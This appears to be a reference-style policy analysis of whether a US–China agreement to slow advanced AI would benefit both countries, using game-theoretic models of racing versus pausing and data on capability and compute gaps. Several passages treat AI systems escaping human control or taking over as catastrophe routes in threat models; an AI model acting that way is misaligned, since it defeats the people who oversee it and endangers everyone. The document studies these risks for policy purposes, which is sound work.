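# Whether a US–China agreement on advanced AI would serve both countries, and how leaders who see a race might be persuaded or replaced

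## The question, the two countries and the basic games

The United States and China build almost all of the world's frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Some companies in both countries hope to reach superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans in nearly all intellectual work. The US administration shortens the word to "SI" and uses it for advanced AI in general. Many officials in Washington, and some in Beijing, hold the race view, the belief that the decisive question about AI is which country gets ahead and that restraint therefore mainly helps the rival. Others fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. Such a failure would harm both countries, whichever built the system.

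Would an agreement between the United States and China to limit or slow the most dangerous AI development leave each country better off by its own standards? People with different politics now take the idea seriously. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to discuss loss of control at their September 2026 meeting despite the lack of trust between them. That same month, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, tied any American slowdown to matching Chinese restraint. Official talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026.

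### What an agreement could mean

A modest agreement could set up a hotline for incidents, which wouldn't require either country to give up anything it wants to build. If an AI agent running in one country broke into a power grid in the other, officials could ask their counterparts within minutes whether anyone had ordered it.

Shared safety tests would require a little more from both countries. Laboratories or government institutes in each would check new models for the same dangers, such as help with making bioweapons, and share their findings. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Chan (2026) suggested common safety protocols and channels for reporting suspicious use. He appealed to self-interest, since a capable criminal could split a job between American and Chinese models so that no single company would see all of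 it.

Governments can also rule out particular uses. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* describes the unofficial and official talks that led to this statement. The statement does not provide for inspections or slow the development of stronger models.

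A verified slowdown would do that. Both governments would keep the largest training runs within agreed limits, most likely on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs), and would accept verification, which lets each side check that the other is complying. A halt would stop all work beyond a set level until both governments judged it safe to continue.

The more ambitious an agreement is, the more a country can lose if the other cheats. A government that ignores a hotline annoys its partner. Under an agreement to slow or halt development, the worry is breakout, which is a secret or open return to forbidden development. A country that noticed a breakout too late might never recover its position.

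### Three races under one name

Officials who speak of "the AI race" usually run together three contests, and the case for an agreement is different in each.

One contest is commercial, with companies competing for customers and governments wanting AI to spread through their economies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's focus on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines such as robots to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. Chan also reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. But American companies earn far more. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Second place in this contest still pays well, and a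 pact to sell or use less AI would make both countries poorer. An agreement could usefully add little beyond common technical standards.

Military use is different, because an army's strength matters only relative to another's. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence contractors warned of China's ambitions. Both countries have reason to fear accidents and escalation at machine speed, and the natural remedy is to ban particular uses. Compliance is hard to check, because a drone's software can't be seen from outside.

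The third contest is to be first to superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief among US officials that the winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that no rival could undo. If they are right, the country that comes second may gain very little, and neither will want to slow down alone. But the winner would gain nothing either if the system escaped its control. The case for an agreement is therefore strongest in this contest, but so is the temptation to cheat.

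Chan doubts that both countries are running this third race. He told the committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy, not to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If so, Beijing would give up little by renouncing superintelligence, but it would also have less reason to let inspectors into its data centres to get a deal.

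### How far apart the two countries are

What each side would give up depends partly on where it stands now. Analysts usually measure the gap in capability by how many months Chinese models take to match American ones. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, every leading model from 2023 through December 2025, when the data end, was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

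US government testers separately reached a similar figure. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). In July it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run) when it was released, though still behind the best American systems (CAISI 2026).

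Other figures make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that only 2.7% separated the top American and Chinese models, and described this as near parity. But that figure measures a difference in scores, not time, and when scores cluster near the top of a test, a few points can represent months of work. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. This compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the US, but Chinese companies make some of the strongest open models, so it hints that the national gap may have narrowed this year.

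Part of the disagreement comes from how the delay is measured. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. Counting from the nearest American model above it makes the delay too short, and counting from the nearest one below makes it too long. Analysts can also fit smooth curves to both countries' results. Comparisons of released models leave out whatever laboratories have not released. The best-supported estimate is seven or eight months, and Dan Wang gave a range of six to nine in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026.

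The gap in compute is much larger. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so their shipments appear in customs records. Epoch AI used these records and data on Chinese production to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of those chips are weak. Chinese factories cannot make up the difference soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need.

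Smuggling and overseas rentals make these totals uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Ratios of American to Chinese compute therefore vary with what the analyst counts. Wang gives seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives nine to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, and projects six or seven to one for 2027 unless controls tighten. Its scenarios for 2030 range between three to one and 17 to one, depending on American policy and how fast China's chip production grows.

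### Three games

Game theory is a compact way to ask whether two rivals could both gain from restraint. Suppose each country can either race or restrain itself. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's rank for the United States and the second is its rank for China, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

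| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and end with 2 each when they could have had 3. A promise changes nothing, because each side would break it even if it fully trusted the other. Only an agreement that penalizes cheating can help. When rivals meet repeatedly, the threat of later retaliation may be penalty enough, but it won't deter cheating if a single win settles the contest for good.

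The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, differs only in that each side likes mutual restraint best, even better than racing while its rival holds back.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two stable outcomes are mutual restraint and a race. Which one the countries reach depends on how confident each is that the other will hold back. If we treat the numbers as amounts and let *p* be the United States' estimate of the chance that China will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is a disaster worth −5 instead of 1, *p* must be above seven eighths. A government that prefers a deal could then still refuse one because it is only 80% sure of its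 partner.

Sheng (2025), in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, uses the prisoner's dilemma to describe relations between Washington and Beijing, but blames the deadlock on distrust, saying both see that cooperation would help but neither can rely on the other. That description fits the assurance game better. The dialogue Sheng recommends can build confidence, which helps in an assurance game. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side would still do better by defecting, even if it were sure the other would cooperate.

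The security dilemma explains how confidence drains away. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response, which the first state reads as proof of hostility. Suppose that both countries really have assurance preferences, but that each takes the other for a player who would race no matter what. Washington then believes it is in this game:

| | China restrains | China races |
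|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States assumes that China will race whatever the United States does, so it races too. Beijing reasons from the same table with the countries swapped and also races. Each government then sees the other racing and concludes that its assumption was right.

American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, have had something of this effect. Chan says they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and also driven Beijing into an all-out effort to make its own chips. The Cairo Review goes further and warns that uncertainty over who is about to win could lead either government to consider attacking the other's data centres, or lead Beijing to move against Taiwan. This is conjecture about how frightened leaders would behave, but they would only need to believe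 that one side was ahead, even if neither was.

Which of these games the two countries are in depends on how their leaders value each outcome and on the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose a leader values the shared benefits of mutual restraint at 6, winning alone at 10, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If racing alone carries a chance *q* of losing control, its expected value is 10(1 − *q*). The leader would therefore race against a rival who holds back if the risk is below 40%, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but would prefer to hold back too if it is higher. If winning alone is worth only 7, because the loser soon catches up, the threshold falls to about 14%.

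A third possible game is deadlock, which leaves no room for a deal because a leader prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. If winning is worth 10, a leader who is 90% sure of winning and sees a 10% risk of catastrophe values the race at 10 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1, which is more than restraint is worth. If the risk rises to 50%, the race is worth 4.5, which is less than restraint. The two governments may also hold different beliefs and so be playing different games. There is a formal model of a mutual moratorium that treats these quantities more carefully.

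Much of the disagreement in Washington is about these same numbers. Rhodium sees the central question as whether AI that builds its own successors would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have more gradual effects. That is a dispute over the winner's advantage, meaning how much better off the first country to get there is than the second.

### Who decides

The payoffs that matter are the ones that a fairly small number of people believe in.

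In the United States, the president has the most freedom to act. Trump can set up a hotline or sign an executive agreement on his own authority, but a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Below him, the department formally responsible for a policy doesn't always have the most influence over it. The Commerce Department issues export controls, but Rhodium reports that the Treasury, under Scott Bessent, and the National Security Council wrote and directed the major rule of November 2026. Among other things, that rule stopped Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres. Advisers from the technology industry, such as Elon Musk and David Sacks, have their own agendas. Congress can write controls into law, hold hearings and refuse to pay for inspectors. Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and the new Congress sits from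 January.

Company heads have unusual influence because their firms own the technology. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Industry leaders disagree about China. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, holds that the United States can pace its own work only if controls slow China at the same time. Jensen Huang, who resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance. Both positions suit the firms' business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia sells chips. Commercial interest is also a reason for caution about Palantir and Scale AI, which, Transformer recounts, pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China and won lucrative Pentagon contracts.

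In China, top authority rests with Xi, as general secretary of the Communist Party, and the Politburo Standing Committee. They set the aims, which pass to ministries and provinces through plans such as the "AI Plus" initiative. The National Development and Reform Commission drafts the economic plans, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip and software industries, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services offered to the public, and the Foreign Ministry speaks for the country abroad. Huawei coordinates much of the effort to make chips domestically. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of reaching AGI, although in Chan's reading the policymakers above them have other priorities. Outsiders see far less of the arguments among these bodies than of those in Washington. Scientists and scholars, many of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, advise the ministries,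 and some lecture at the Politburo's study sessions, so they can bring warnings about loss of control to the leadership.

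## A game-theoretic model of a mutual moratorium

Many critics of a moratorium on superintelligence assume that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, so neither will stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when this assumption holds. It assigns values to a state's possible gains and losses, then calculates how bad a loss of control would have to look before a purely selfish state preferred to pause. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Any resulting bias is more likely to be in the model's assumptions than in its algebra, which anyone can check.

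### What goes into the model

Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. The leading state is the Frontrunner and the other is the Laggard. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses to a rival who keeps control of its system gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 0, second place is as good as first, and if it is 1, the winner takes everything. If the winning system escapes control, both states get −*C*.

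The scale sets victory, *W*, at 1 and defeat by a rival whose system works as intended at 0. If *C* is 2, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is twice as large as the gain from defeat to victory. A leader who thinks foreign domination is as bad as human extinction has a *C* of 0 and, in this model, will usually race.

The capability gap, Δ, combines things like computing power, research progress and the size of the economy. If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the two are level and approaches one as the lead grows. A larger σ reduces the effect of a given lead. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, but it behaves more like luck, because one of the two states always wins in the formula.

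In the model, pausing is safe and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, but a state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, that factor is about 4.5, so if the two states are otherwise equal, the one that races wins 82% of the time. The contest ends when one state succeeds, so the danger depends only on the winner's choice.

In the model, if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence eventually, and does so safely. A moratorium would be worth less than the model assumes if nobody learned more about how to control the technology before it ended.

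The 15% is a judgement that falls among several survey estimates. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, but that researchers give higher odds to a wider class of disasters, such as a permanent loss of control. Among more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad, and respondents to an older survey put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad results at 31%. But the surveys covered the risk from advanced AI as a whole, while the model's figure should cover only the extra risk from hurrying, which may be a good deal smaller.

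Experts also disagree about the total. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that 40% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also cite a review from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A government that wanted to use 2% or 30% instead of 15% could find respected experts to support either figure.

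### Thresholds and four worlds

Each state has two thresholds. Above the first, *C* is high enough that pausing is the best reply to a rival who pauses. Above the second, pausing is the best reply even to a rival who races. If *L* is the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice, and *B* is 0.15/σ, the thresholds are:

- against a pausing rival, *C* = (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*L* − 1
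- against a racing rival, *C* = (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*L* − 1

Both rise with *L*, because a state that expects to lose a fair contest has the most to gain by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues map their results for three combinations of *W* and σ. Putting those values into the formulas gives the first three rows below. The last two rows add a lead large enough to give the Frontrunner an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

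| Setting | State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | Either | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Level, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | Either | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Level, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Either | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Large lead, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | Frontrunner | Any *C* | *C* above 1.4 |
| Large lead, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | Laggard | *C* above 3.6 | *C* above 16.4 |

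The combinations produce four "worlds", named by Roussel and colleagues. In the first row, if *C* is below 1.6, both states race whatever the other does (Preemption). If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game (Trust). If *C* is above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when there is a gap between the Frontrunner and the Laggard. In the last two rows, if *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears an accident, while the Laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake.

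If the United States is the Frontrunner, a bigger American lead makes Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing. A mutual pause needs both, and by these formulas it requires the lowest *C* when the two states are exactly level. This is in tension with the idea that America should first pull far ahead and then offer a deal from strength. Washington could offset Beijing's reluctance by promising to share the benefits. If that lowered *W* from 1 to 0.7, the Laggard's first threshold in the table would fall from 3.6 to 2.2.

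Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but they think the room is growing because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. As evidence, they cite open letters from researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the government safety institutes that followed, and opinion polls. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and all of it is indirect, since a minister can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still think that losing to a rival would be worse. The algebra shows that a selfish state would pause if *C* were high enough, but not how high Trump and Xi think *C* is.

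### A simplified example

The example that follows is this reference's own. It drops the capability gap and the luck, and changes one assumption about risk.

The model has two equally capable countries. A safe win is again worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning or losing safely, so each expects 1 − *W*/2. A country that races alone is sure to finish first. Each country that races adds an independent 15% chance of catastrophe, so if both race, the chance of avoiding one is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%.

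With *W* at 1, the payoffs to one of the countries are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **Race** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.361 − 0.2775*C* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 exceeds 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which requires *C* to be above 2.33. If the rival races, pausing is better when −0.15*C* exceeds 0.361 − 0.2775*C*, which requires *C* to be above 2.83.

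When *C* is below 2.33, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a *C* of 2, a country gets 0.55 from racing alone, 0.5 from mutual restraint, −0.19 from a mutual race and −0.3 from restraint alone. Between 2.33 and 2.83, it is an assurance game. At a *C* of 2.5, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above about 63%. Above 2.83, neither country wants to race, whatever its rival does.

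A smaller prize makes restraint easier. With *W* at 0.7, mutual restraint is worth 0.65, so the first threshold is (0.85 − 0.65)/0.15, or 1.33. Against a racing rival, restraint yields 0.255 − 0.15*C* and racing yields 0.470 − 0.2775*C*, so the second threshold is about 1.68.

In general, if *r* is the risk that each racer adds, the first threshold is *W*/(2*r*) − 1 and the second is higher by *W*/2. Because *r* is in the denominator, both thresholds rise steeply as the perceived risk falls. If one country's leaders put the risk at 2% and *W* is 1, their first threshold is 0.5/0.02 − 1, or 24. They would have to regard catastrophe as about ten times worse than leaders who put the risk at 15% do before they would consider matching a rival's restraint. Persuading them that the risk is 15% would lower their threshold by almost 22, whereas cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold by only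 1 at a risk of 15%.

Suppose both countries set *C* at 2.5, but one believes the risk is 15% and the other believes it is 2%. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would pause if it could trust its rival to do the same, but it knows it can't, so it races too. If both set *C* at 5, the more worried country stays out even while the other races, because joining in would only add to the danger. A real government would be unlikely to accept that position for long.

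The case for a pause depends on how much more likely catastrophe is under racing than under pausing, and that difference may be much less than 15 percentage points. If a careful programme still carried a 10% chance of catastrophe and a lone racer raised it to 15%, mutual restraint would be worth 0.45 − 0.1*C*, and the first threshold would rise from 2.33 to 8. People who think superintelligence is dangerous however slowly anyone builds it therefore have a weaker case for this kind of pause than people who think time would solve the problem. The first group has to argue for not building it at all.

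A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, takes up that case. If neither country builds, nothing changes and both get zero. If one builds alone, it either wins or loses control. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the chance of disaster reaches the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough. If the chance is 15%, disaster must be about 5.7 times as bad. The 2.33 above expresses the same condition, with payoffs measured from defeat instead of from the present day.

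This crossover does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, so fear of a Chinese victory can't by itself turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. That fear does raise how much trust a country needs before it will hold back.

All these calculations treat a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list this among their model's limits, giving the example of an American party facing a presidential election, whose short-term moves to hold office can work against the country's long-term interest. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that an ageing leader's gamble could also differ from the nation's, because superintelligence soon might mean the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it, and for them the relevant *r* is close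 to zero.

### How earlier models reached their results

Economists and philosophers had modelled the race before, with different answers. Most of the differences come from a single assumption in each model.

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Competition pushed the teams towards the lowest level of safety, and knowing more about a rival's progress could increase the danger, because teams that knew where they stood took fewer precautions. Roussel and colleagues say their own model produces two additional worlds, Trust and Subversion, because it replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing, and allows catastrophe to be worse than total defeat. The second change matters because fear of an accident does little to restrain a competitor for whom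 losing would be at least as bad.

"Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races" (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, reaches a more hopeful result, which is that changing what rivals know about each other can promote cooperation. This assumes that policy can alter what each side knows. Like Armstrong's group, they found that it helps if the winner's advantage is smaller. Together, the two papers suggest that the effect of openness depends on what is revealed. Countries may be reassured to learn that a rival is complying with an agreement, but finding out that it is one step behind may start a sprint.

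Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. A system able to overpower a nuclear-armed state would be just as deadly to its owner if it escaped. A rival that expected it to be built would have reason to attack first, and the people controlling it could overthrow their own country's constitution. Rational states would therefore prefer that nobody built it, which puts them in an assurance game.

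One of the paper's examples shows how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on the rival. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese domination and loss of control as equally bad, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the choice, even if the risk of losing control stayed the same.

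Katzke and Futerman argue less convincingly that a modest degree of trust would be enough. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint alone 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Yet a race is so dangerous in their account partly because they assume that falling under a rival's power is among the worst things that can happen to a state, and a state that holds back alone runs that risk. If restraint alone were worth −50, the state would need to be 86% sure that its rival would also hold back.

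Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that the race view describes a prisoner's dilemma, but think it gets the payoffs wrong. They list five routes to catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- takeover by AI whose goals conflict with human ones
- misuse by whoever controls it
- a preventive war
- a series of disruptions that ends in collapse
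- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as their users ask

These hypotheses rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who rejects one still has to answer the others. In the simplified example, this is an argument for a higher *r*. The hypotheses also support a lower *W*, since it is questionable whether developing advanced AI first would let a state dominate everyone else.

James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, gives a reason to think *W* is low. He expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. That would make second place bearable and a deal easier. But Fearon is also sceptical of the threat, and asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Someone who doubts that superintelligence could defeat an army may also doubt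 that it could escape and destroy humanity, which would lower their estimates of *r* and *C* as well as *W*. In the models, these quantities vary independently, but people's estimates of them tend to move together. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

The agreement among these papers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Leonard Dung co-authored three of them, including the one by Roussel and colleagues.

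### Who adds the risk, and what repetition does

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, presents a simpler model with a less partisan purpose. It compares a country's expected gain from accelerating while its rival keeps to a normal pace with the harm a rushed system would do to both countries. The gain is the rise in the country's chance of coming first multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If acceleration raises that chance from 50% to 80%, and first place is worth 10 more than second, the gain is 3. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 3, and in a coordination game that works like the assurance game if it is above 3.

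The RAND model has no counterpart to Safe Harmony. However large the shared cost, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because the full cost arises as soon as one country rushes. A second racer adds no danger and might as well try to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that stays out keeps a small chance of winning safely, so extreme fear can hold it back, but between equals *C* has to reach 8.9. In the simplified example, every racer adds new risk, so a *C* of 2.83 is enough. Whether a frightened country would hold back alone depends heavily on what happens after the first system arrives. Joining the race is much less attractive if a second, careless project could still cause a disaster.

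A one-time choice is also unrealistic, since governments revise their policies every year. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the countries choose again in each round until AGI appears. They find that cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development leaves the countries better off in the meantime than a mutual race does.

The first condition becomes harder to meet as the technology advances. Suppose that breaking an agreement has a net benefit of 1 if AGI arrives that round. When the chance of arrival is 10%, a country will keep to the steady pace if its ordinary returns from doing so are at least 0.11 higher than from breaking away. When the chance is 50%, they must be at least 1 higher. Repetition therefore supports an agreement best while AGI is far off, which is an argument for making one early. The second condition may not hold, because faster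 development can also bring companies more revenue sooner.

Root (2026), another RAND author, is more pessimistic about repeated play. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a one-off game in which the United States and China would both do best economically by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, sudden "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time, and risk is also the variable that matters most to Roussel and colleagues.

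### Models in which fear does not restrain

In the models so far, a large enough fear of catastrophe can change a state's choice. Two other models exclude this possibility, and they provide the clearest argument for expecting a race.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume that governments care about relative power. They model a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. In the model, making AI safer slows the growth of capability, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and each country cuts safety to the lowest level it can get away with. Catalini, Hui and Wu call slowing automation a futile policy goal, given the incentives of firms and nations. They recommend making firms pay for the harm they cause and investing in checking what AI systems do.

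The formula leads to racing because it has no term for catastrophe. Catalini and colleagues justify this omission by saying that defeat is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. That may well describe how security officials think, since a defence minister answers for this year's balance of power and not for a loss of control that hasn't happened. It is much less convincing as advice to a government, because it treats a risk as zero on the grounds that it lies in the future.

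The formula also does not always produce the prisoner's dilemma they say it does. Suppose each country reaches a capability of 2 if both race and 1 if both hold back. With ψ at 1, each country's security is zero in both cases, so neither gains from mutual restraint. With ψ at 0.5, both prefer the mutual race, which makes the game a deadlock. Both prefer mutual restraint only when ψ is above 1, meaning that each country minds its rival's strength more than it values its own. If relative power were all that counted, the prospects for a deal would often be worse than in a prisoner's dilemma. Adding a term for shared catastrophe would reopen the question of whether both countries prefer restraint, and would bring back *r* and *C*.

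*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) presents a harder challenge because its model includes the catastrophe and still produces a race. Both countries have already begun development, and each must decide when to deploy. The first to deploy wins the prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it isn't. The loss from disaster cancels out when a country compares going first with coming second, because it is the same in both cases.

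Suppose deployment costs 1 and the system has an 85% chance of being safe. A country will go first if the prize is worth more than 1/0.85, or about 1.2, however bad a disaster would be. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is above 18.8. For any prize between those two figures, both countries rush to deploy even though each expects to end up worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible disaster gets worse.

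The problem gets worse still when each country thinks its own engineers are more careful. Suppose a government thinks its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. If a disaster means a loss of 100, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of 10, so the government would deploy even if winning brought no other benefit. In this case, growing alarm about a disaster speeds up the race. Tan finds the same reasoning among company heads, including Amodei, who have justified building powerful AI by arguing that less careful people would otherwise get there first. Warnings about loss of control could therefore backfire with a leader who accepts them but believes that only the other side would be reckless.

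The cancellation depends on the assumption that one country's waiting does not reduce the danger, because the other will deploy anyway. Tan acknowledges this difference from the RAND model, which describes the choice before a race has begun. The assumption would no longer hold if both countries kept an agreement not to deploy. Tan also proposes making the winner share the prize, which would have an effect similar to lowering *W*. Sharing would shrink the incentive to go first, and an equal split would eliminate it.

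Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the rival will race regardless or whether one's own behaviour can influence its choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Tan's starting point does not yet describe both countries, and an American sprint would help make it true.

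## The case for keeping a US lead instead of making a deal

The best-known statement of the race view is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He forecast AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards, with the US government taking control of the work by 2028. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply from the Future of Life Institute (Brakel, 2024), quotes his warning that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first."

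The belief was already shaping policy. The Cairo Review traces it to 2021 and 2022, when Washington's general worry about misuse of advanced AI narrowed to China. The first sweeping export controls followed in October 2022. The Trump administration made the race part of its official strategy in July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which presents global dominance in AI as a contest the United States has to win. The plan includes faster permits for data centres, exports of complete American AI systems to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. It also addresses the dangers of AI by funding research on understanding and controlling AI systems. But it treats international bodies mainly as places to counter Chinese influence, and it proposes no agreement with Beijing.

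The strongest version of the argument rests on five claims. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the others. China's government would misuse that advantage, and it would cheat on any agreement meant to prevent the race. A US lead would give American developers time to make their systems safe, and export controls can preserve that lead without China's consent.

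### How decisive a lead would be

Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He reasoned that a data centre could soon do the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could then put ten million of them on weapons research, ten million on making drones and ten million on intelligence work.

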